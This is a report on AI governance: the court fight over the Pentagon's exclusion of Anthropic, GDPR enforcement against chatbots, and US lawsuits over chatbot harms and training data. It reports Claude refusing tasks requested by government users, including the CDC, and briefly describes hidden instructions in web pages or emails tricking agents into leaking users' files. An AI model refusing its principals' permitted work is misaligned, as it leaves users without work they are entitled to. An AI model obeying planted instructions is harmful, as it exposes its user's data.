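Anthropic had less success with the other statute. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled for the Department, two to one.

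Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found ample support for the view that using Claude posed a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic and the Department had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The Department could not be sure that Claude would work when needed.

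Lin had read similar evidence very differently. She found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the public version of Claude when it refused the agency's requests, and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation in a comment to a software supplier, but Amodei later told the Department that the company had no objection.

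The wording of the two statutes accounts for much of the difference between the rulings.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest description of the conduct | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Before the decision, or afterwards if the need is urgent |
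| Court that hears a challenge | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive. A developer that builds limits into its model could therefore create a supply chain risk even if it meant no harm and told its customer about the limits.

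The two courts gave conflicting accounts of Hegseth's reasons for excluding Anthropic, so different wording does not explain their disagreement about free speech. Lin thought the government had acted because Anthropic criticised it in public, while Katsas thought the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential. Lin was also judging Trump's instruction and Hegseth's sweeping ban on contractors, which look more like punishment than an exclusion from the Department's own supply chain does. But the exclusions the two courts reviewed came from the same decision by Hegseth.

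### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson disagreed with the majority about what section 4713 means. Using the same methods of interpretation, along with the statute's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The best account of her reasoning is *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

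Henderson also objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions on its product would be a supply chain risk as soon as the Department found those restrictions unreasonable. Software companies routinely limit what customers may do with their products, so the definition could cover a great deal of ordinary business.

The text offers some support for both readings. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in its list, the introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that the other conduct need not be malicious. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it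 had in mind. Henderson's reading is more convincing, because the majority's leaves little difference between attacking a customer and disagreeing with one.

The majority's position has a reasonable practical concern behind it. Thayer (2026), criticising Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the Department. According to Michael, Anthropic had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. No commander would want to depend on that. It is a good reason to buy a different model, but Lawfare points out that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers" to stop using a vendor.

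### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

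For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that subcontractors do for it, but section 4713 does not let it stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. Government lawyers had conceded a similar limit on the section 3252 designation. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, and even to write software for its national security systems under a general licence.

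Contractors may avoid Anthropic anyway. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using its products entirely. A company with a large defence contract and a choice of several good models has little reason to risk an argument about where the exclusion ends. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* adds that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Department. The public would then know less about the safeguards that developers give up in private negotiations.

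### Adding safeguards and removing them

Before the dispute, federal purchasing already imposed some demanding checks on Anthropic. Defence officials vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret projects, and the government also had to authorise Claude under its cloud security programme. Cloud providers and the Department test each new Claude model before approving it for military use, and Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The Department can therefore block a model, though only for its own use. Congress has not given any regulator of frontier AI the power to do this.

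The government used the same bargaining power to remove restrictions when it demanded the "any lawful use" term. Hegseth did not need evidence that autonomous weapons or AI surveillance were safe before making developers give up the right to forbid them. Existing law still limits what the military can do, but a developer's restrictions matter most where the law does not yet address what the technology can do. Because competitors accepted the term, Anthropic's refusal could not prevent advanced AI from being used in the ways it objected to, and only meant that the Department would have to use another company's model.

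Anthropic was able to refuse partly because the government still wanted its technology. Hegseth demanded up to six more months of service from the company even as he called it a security risk. In April, while the D.C. Circuit let the exclusion stand, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model. The company's refusal did not protect it from other parts of the government, as Commerce's export letter in June showed. A smaller developer that relied on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

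Hegseth imposed his term with a memo, and a later secretary could use another to require stricter tests before the Department installs a model, or human approval for every strike. Developers that had grown used to defence revenue would have a strong reason to accept those terms too.

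## What have European data protection authorities achieved against generative AI services?

European regulators began restricting generative AI in early 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted its AI Act. They used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law from 2016. Under it, Italy took ChatGPT offline for four weeks and Ireland delayed Meta's AI training by almost a year, but fines have been much less effective.

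### Powers under the GDPR

The GDPR governs the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything a company can do with information about an identifiable living person, including training a model on it. Companies outside Europe have to comply if they offer services to people there.

Every company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. AI developers that train on web pages or social media posts can hardly ask everyone for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". The developer must have a lawful and clearly defined interest and must need the data to pursue it. The interest must also outweigh any harm to the rights of the people concerned. Companies also have to explain what they do with personal data, collect no more than they need and keep it accurate.

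Under Article 58, a national data protection authority can order a company to limit or stop its processing of personal data. People often type personal information into chatbots, so such an order can amount to a shutdown. Authorities can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $6.6 billion.

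A company with its main European office in one EU country deals mostly with that country's authority, which leads cross-border cases and consults the others. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so most of the largest cases go to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Other authorities can take urgent measures under Article 66 of the GDPR to protect people in their own countries, but these last three months at most. A company with no EU office has no lead authority, so each country's authority can act alone.

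### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. OpenAI did not yet have a lead data protection authority at the time. Ten days later, the president of Italy's authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order for OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. A follow-up order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), cites Article 58 as the legal basis.

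The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for its training, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although the service was meant for people over 13. It recounted these objections in its later decision to fine the company, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law. The Garante then agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of demands by 30 April, which it announced in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, a press release. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with several changes:

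- OpenAI published a fuller privacy notice, addressed to non-users as well as users, explaining how it trained its models on personal data.
- People in Europe could use an online form to object to OpenAI training on their data.
- People could ask OpenAI to delete false information about them.
- Users in Italy had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent.

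Only the complaint about false information concerned how the model itself worked. OpenAI said it was technically unable to correct such errors, and the Garante accepted deletion instead and let the service return.

### How the €15 million fine came undone

The Garante continued its investigation, formally accused OpenAI in January 2024 and fined it €15 million that November, the first generative AI fine under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, given people too little information, failed to check ages and failed to report the March 2023 breach. Because OpenAI had not run an information campaign ordered in 2023, the Garante ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. According to ThePrint, OpenAI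 complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's ordinary court, annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost the power to make it. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish DPC recognised it as the company's European establishment. Judge Damiana Colla held that the DPC was the lead authority from then on, even for cases that authorities in other countries had already opened.

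The Garante had argued that it kept jurisdiction over violations that were complete before that date, and had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. Colla found no legal basis for this distinction. The distinction would also force an authority to decide how long each violation lasted, which is a question about the merits, before anyone knew which authority should hear the case. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. It advised that a case can move to a new lead authority until someone takes a final decision. The Garante took its final decision more than eight months after the cut-off date.

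The court did not rule on the 2023 block or examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Colla noted that any authority can still use the urgency procedure.

The day after the ruling, a commentator wrote in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) that the Garante had not decided whether to appeal. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. An official from one country had told the commentator that its decision was ready and would appear imminently, but by March 2026 none of those authorities had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

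The ruling gives a company under investigation a reason to open an office in the country whose regulator it prefers, as long as it does so before the decision is issued. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes the lead authority system as a structural incentive to set up in Ireland. OpenAI would also have had ordinary business reasons to open an office there, but the move saved it €15 million.

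Authorities have had similar trouble enforcing large fines outside AI. In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, although it largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the GDPR. Irish fines become payable only when a court confirms them. Companies have paid barely €20 million of the about €4.5 billion in fines the DPC has imposed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

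### Replika and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its first order against a chatbot in February 2023, two months before it blocked ChatGPT. It told Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, because it was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people and Luka had no working age check. Around the same time, Luka stopped Replika from engaging in erotic conversation, then restored the feature for existing users in March. The timing suggests a link to the order, but the company may have had other reasons. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025. Cross-Border Data Forum omits this fine when it describes the OpenAI decision as Europe's only final one on the launch of generative AI.

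In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Italy did not have to defer to another authority because DeepSeek had no European office. The ban was still in force in March 2026.

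The order covers DeepSeek's handling of users' data but not the model itself, whose weights anyone in Italy can download and run on their own machines.

### Ireland goes to court over Grok

On 7 May 2024 X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In August Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the High Court under section 134 of the country's Data Protection Act, a power for cases of urgent need (Law Society of Ireland, *X halts data processing for AI model*, 2024). No lead authority had used such a power before. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed up to 1 August (DPC, *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). The suspension became permanent in September and the case ended.

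The DPC acted within about three months, but the settlement left the main legal question open. Max Schrems's privacy group noyb complained to nine other authorities that the DPC had avoided the core violations, according to Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan*. The Data Protection Commission (2025) returned to this question in April 2025, when it opened a formal inquiry into whether X had trained Grok lawfully on public posts.

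### When does a model contain personal data?

On the day the Grok case ended, the DPC asked the EDPB for guidance on AI training. National authorities had no common position. Hamburg's authority had argued that summer that language models do not store personal data, because a model consists of numbers and holds no copies of its training documents. But models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and can reproduce a real person's details.

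In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (17 December 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that models are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set and that ordinary queries would produce such data, even by accident. Authorities have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They decide case by case, and look at the developer's records of how it selected data, reduced identifying details and tested the model against extraction attacks.

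The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training. It then considered what happens to a model if the training was unlawful.

| Situation after unlawful training | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer uses a model that still contains personal data | Authorities judge case by case whether the earlier breach makes the later use unlawful |
| Another company uses such a model | Authorities consider whether that company properly checked how the developer had trained it |
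| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach does not affect its use |

An authority can still punish the original breach in all three situations. The Board listed possible remedies, including fines, temporary limits on processing and, if milder measures are not enough, deletion of the training data or the model. Regulators have not used deletion against a frontier developer, and neither has the US Federal Trade Commission. Under the third row, developers can also keep a valuable model after unlawful training if they can prove that it is anonymous.

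One paragraph of the opinion comes close to addressing AI safety. Authorities weighing a developer's interests against people's rights may consider whether the developer has tried to prevent misuse of its model, for example in phishing, disinformation, deepfakes or manipulative agents. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore find it harder to justify training the model. But safeguards are only one factor in the balancing test, and the Board did not set a standard for how well they must work.

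### Meta's pause and return

Meta had planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024 it paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), and it kept its AI assistant out of the EU until March 2025. It sent the DPC revised documents in February 2025 and began training in May.

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the changes Meta had made by then. Meta had notified all users, given them more time to respond, improved the objection form and explained how to make old posts private. It had also added measures to remove identifying details and to filter the training data and the model's outputs. Meta had to report on how well the safeguards worked after a training run. The DPC stressed that it had neither approved the training nor found it compliant.

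The final conditions mainly made it easier for people to find out about the training and refuse. Meta still trained on users' public posts unless they objected, so the Cross-Border Data Forum seems to overstate the change when it says the conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal.

A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training, but on 23 May 2025 the court refused an injunction after a preliminary examination. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective way to pursue it with less data. They noted that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. Hamburg's authority had considered using the urgency procedure against Meta, but dropped this a few days later.

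### Reviewing products before launch

Much of the work on AI by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) never becomes a formal case. Companies can show the DPC a product before launch, a process that its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes as voluntary and similar to a regulatory sandbox. The DPC discussed about 180 AI products and services in this way between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

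LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it planned to train AI models on its members' data. Before it started in November, it agreed to use less data, take it from a shorter period, protect under-18s better, and filter out sensitive material such as posts in trade union groups.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and complete tasks such as booking a restaurant table. Staff at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked for a technical demonstration of the underlying system to see the guardrails that OpenAI said it had built. This is the closest any of these authorities is known to have come to inspecting a frontier developer's safety measures. The changes that followed were limited to a help page and the notices shown to new users, including a warning to monitor the agent. OpenAI launched it in the EU in July 2025.

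### Agents and private messages in 2026

In February 2026 the DPC opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images, some of them of children, that people had apparently made with Grok without the subjects' consent, according to *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026), a notice from Malta's authority, the IDPC. US state attorneys general also pursued the matter. An order in this case could restrict what Grok generates, which would go further than the earlier disputes over training data.

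AI agents raised a new problem in the autumn. An agent with access to someone's email can also read what friends and colleagues wrote, and they may not know it. X had trained models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X stopped in November after the DPC asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites POLITICO.

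On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced a broader result in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents or similar tools, and have now promised not to. The DPC told them that such training breaks the GDPR, and said it would take further action where necessary to make sure they keep their word. It got these promises after only weeks of discussion, and they cover some of the most valuable data that agents can reach, but outsiders will find it hard to check compliance.

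### Proposals to change the law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems, but would give people an unconditional right to object. They would also allow small amounts of sensitive data to remain in a training set after the developer has tried to remove it. Finally, they would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would count as personal only for a company that could reasonably identify the person.

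The first change would mostly write into law what the Board and the Cologne court already accept. The new definition could matter more, because a developer might argue that it cannot identify the people in its data and so falls outside the law. The European Parliament and national governments must agree before these changes take effect. Until then, authorities apply the 2016 text.

### Is privacy law the wrong tool?

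Critics object that the GDPR fits generative AI poorly. It is meant to protect people from misuse of their information, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A developer could train a model on computer code and scientific papers, remove every personal detail, and produce a system that is very good at cyberattacks. The GDPR would not apply to that model's training, although a harmless chatbot that recites someone's address would violate it. Some duties are also hard to meet, as OpenAI found when the Garante wanted it to correct false statements.

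Defenders of using the GDPR reply that it was the law available at the time. When the Garante acted, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the AI Act was still a draft, and many of that act's duties have since faced delays. The GDPR gave authorities staff, powers to investigate and a penalty that even the largest companies take seriously. Without those powers, they could have done little more than publish advice.

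The reply is convincing on privacy, where authorities obtained real changes to notices, age checks and the data companies use, but not on dangerous capabilities. No authority in these cases publicly required a frontier developer to limit what a model can do, test it for dangerous abilities or delay it until it passed a safety test. Meta's output filters and the guardrail demonstration for ChatGPT Agent came closest, but both concerned users' privacy. Luka changed Replika more, but Luka was not a frontier developer.

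Authorities may have more grounds to act against AI agents. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data secure, and an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or an email can sometimes trick an agent into handing over its user's files. An authority could reasonably demand evidence that a developer has tested for such attacks, and order the agent offline if it does badly. That would make one kind of safety testing a legal duty without changing the law, although the duty would cover only agents that handle personal data.

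## Do private lawsuits change what AI developers do?

Private claimants can sue an AI developer without waiting for a regulator or a new law. Bereaved families, authors, a legal publisher and Elon Musk have all sued AI companies under rules that mostly predate the technology. Some of these companies changed their products within weeks of a filing. Courts have moved much more slowly. In December 2026, the families suing OpenAI over deaths were still waiting for a decision on whether it was liable.

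### What a claimant has to prove

Many injury suits rely on negligence, which is part of the common law. The claimant has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the developer had to take reasonable care to protect people like the claimant.
- **Breach:** it took less care than a reasonable company would have.
- **Causation:** this lack of care led to the injury.
- **Damage:** the law compensates that kind of injury, such as death, physical harm or damage to property.

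Causation is hardest to prove when a person's own decision came between the chatbot and the harm. Courts have often held that a suicide or a crime breaks the causal link between someone else's earlier negligence and the harm. OpenAI faces a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

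Product liability concerns the product more than the company's behaviour. Under strict liability, even a careful manufacturer pays for injuries caused by its defective products. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* argue that ChatGPT fails the first test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. A company can also be liable for failing to warn users about a danger.

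Product liability rules developed around physical goods, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The answer determines whether a claimant can use these rules, which are well developed and which some people consider highly punitive, according to a presentation from George Mason University (2026).

Developers may also have two broader defences. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum from most suits over its users' posts. But a chatbot composes its own answers, so a developer would struggle to attribute them to someone else. Character Technologies, the defendant in the best-known chatbot case, did not use this defence when it asked the judge to dismiss the suit.

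It relied on free speech instead. According to the think tank AEI, courts have repeatedly dismissed negligence and product liability claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and let its witnesses testify under oath. The judge can then decide the case without a trial (summary judgment) if nobody disputes the important facts. Most cases settle before trial.

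A lawsuit can affect what a company does in three ways. A judgment can award damages or impose an injunction, and an appeal court's reasoning binds lower courts in its territory. A settlement binds only the parties, but they can agree to terms that no judge would have ordered. A company may also change its product while the case is pending, to limit further claims or bad publicity, and it can usually reverse the change later.

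### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where people talk to AI characters, many of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after sexualised conversations with one of the characters, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. The same week, Character Technologies announced changes to its models for minors and a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line.

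On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also found that the companies had a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", but accepted that users have a right to receive it.

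The law professor Eric Goldman strongly criticised the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that words strung together are plainly speech and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. His first point is persuasive, but the second goes too far, because a judge can ask whether an app checks ages without examining any conversations. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic sites.

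On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). This was the largest product change in any of the chatbot cases. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. But the Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a complaint that minors could still set up romantic and explicit scenarios between AI characters through a feature called Stories.

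Garcia's suit was one of several pressures on the company. The month before the announcement, the FTC sent it detailed questions about child safety, and the day before, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The suit probably contributed a great deal, since other families sued after Garcia did, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the threat of new regulation.

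Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, about fifteen months after filing suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also settled with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers did not disclose any terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026).

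In October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and sought a buyer, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Investors once valued it at more than a billion dollars (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most private suits against a company, so anyone still suing may have to seek payment alongside its other creditors.

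### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used. That day OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. On 29 September it introduced parental controls, which include alerts to parents when its system detects signs of acute distress.

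In court, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Other families brought similar cases. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, ordered that a group of them be coordinated so that they could share discovery and legal rulings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) lists 13 cases, while most other accounts list 12. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Murphy also put the cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned.

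The lawyers' request for coordination described eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Parental controls, OpenAI's first response, could have helped only the two youngest. The coordinated cases all concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, but said it did so because few people still chose it.

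*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers for a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action on 13 October 2026 over OpenAI's collection of children's data, and that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco the next day. One of the four concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December, fifteen months after the Raines sued, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

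xAI faces a different kind of injury claim. Women are suing over sexual deepfakes of them that Grok generated, and in September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause their proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

### Copyright and the $1.5 billion settlement

Developers train models on copied books, articles and code and defend the copying as fair use, an American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

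Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models within two days of each other in June 2025. Judge William Alsup heard a suit that three authors had filed against Anthropic in August 2024. He held that training on books was fair use, because the company used them to produce something very different from the originals. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought. But the company had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use.

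Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but only because they made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. In his view, training on copyrighted books without permission will often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

Alsup's ruling on piracy exposed Anthropic to enormous damages. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the authors' class action came to cover about 482,000 works:

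482,000 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

In September 2025, just over a year after the authors sued, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Anthropic did not have to delete any models or stop training on books.

The company had begun to change how it obtained books before anyone sued. According to Alsup's ruling, it grew wary of pirated copies for legal reasons, and in early 2024 it hired an executive to find a lawful supply. The prospect of liability had pushed it towards buying books, although it kept the pirated library.

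The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use came from a much older case. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos using headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law written by Westlaw's editors. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held on 29 September that this was not fair use, because ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, to compete directly with it.

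Chatbot developers can argue fairly easily that their position differs from ROSS's. The judge noted that ROSS's system did not generate new text, and most chatbots do not aim to replace one particular book or database.

The court also held that copyright protects the headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording if there are very few ways to express the underlying idea.

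Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020. In 2023 the trial judge largely declined to decide the case without a trial, but he reversed himself in February 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. ROSS had already closed in January 2021, less than a year after the suit began, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The suit took its product off the market more than five years before the appeal court ruled for Thomson Reuters.

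Copyright suits can make training data more expensive and push developers towards licensed sources, but they give developers little reason to test whether their models can help with a cyberattack.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's suit could have affected a frontier developer more than any of the other suits. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit. He claimed that its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves by turning it into a business. If he had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI to restructure.

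The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she agreed with it and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The law sets a time limit for each type of claim. Musk sued in 2024. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI argued any harm had occurred before the cut-off dates, which were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The jury therefore never considered whether Altman and Brockman had done what Musk alleged. The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk announced an appeal. The verdict could clear the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026).

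OpenAI softened its restructuring plan in May 2025, when it agreed to leave the non-profit in control. Musk's suit was pending, but the company attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and two state attorneys general.

### Are lawsuits faster than legislation?

People who favour litigation often say that it works faster than legislation. The answer depends on which event counts as the result.

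| Case | Harm | Suit filed | Changes in conduct | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | February 2024 | October 2024 | Crisis pop-up, October 2024; no open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Settled, January 2026 |
| *Raine* | April 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | No ruling on liability |
| Authors against Anthropic | From 2021 | August 2024 | Search for a lawful supply of books, early 2024 | Settled; final approval July 2026 |
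| Thomson Reuters against ROSS | Before 2020 | 2020 | ROSS closed, January 2021 | ROSS lost its appeal, September 2026 |

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is a useful comparison with *Garcia* because it addresses the same harm. A state senator introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it that October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to an AI.

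The law took effect 22 months after Sewell Setzer's death. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors came after 21 months, so the lawsuit produced a major change only about a month sooner than the legislature did. It produced a first, smaller response much sooner, eight months after his death. Raine's parents got a first response less than six months after their son's death.

The statute also reached further, since it applies to every company that offers companion chatbots in California, whether or not anyone has sued it. It lets injured users sue for violations, which gives future claimants a clearer standard than negligence does. Lawsuits and legislation have reinforced each other in this field, and Garcia campaigned for the bill.

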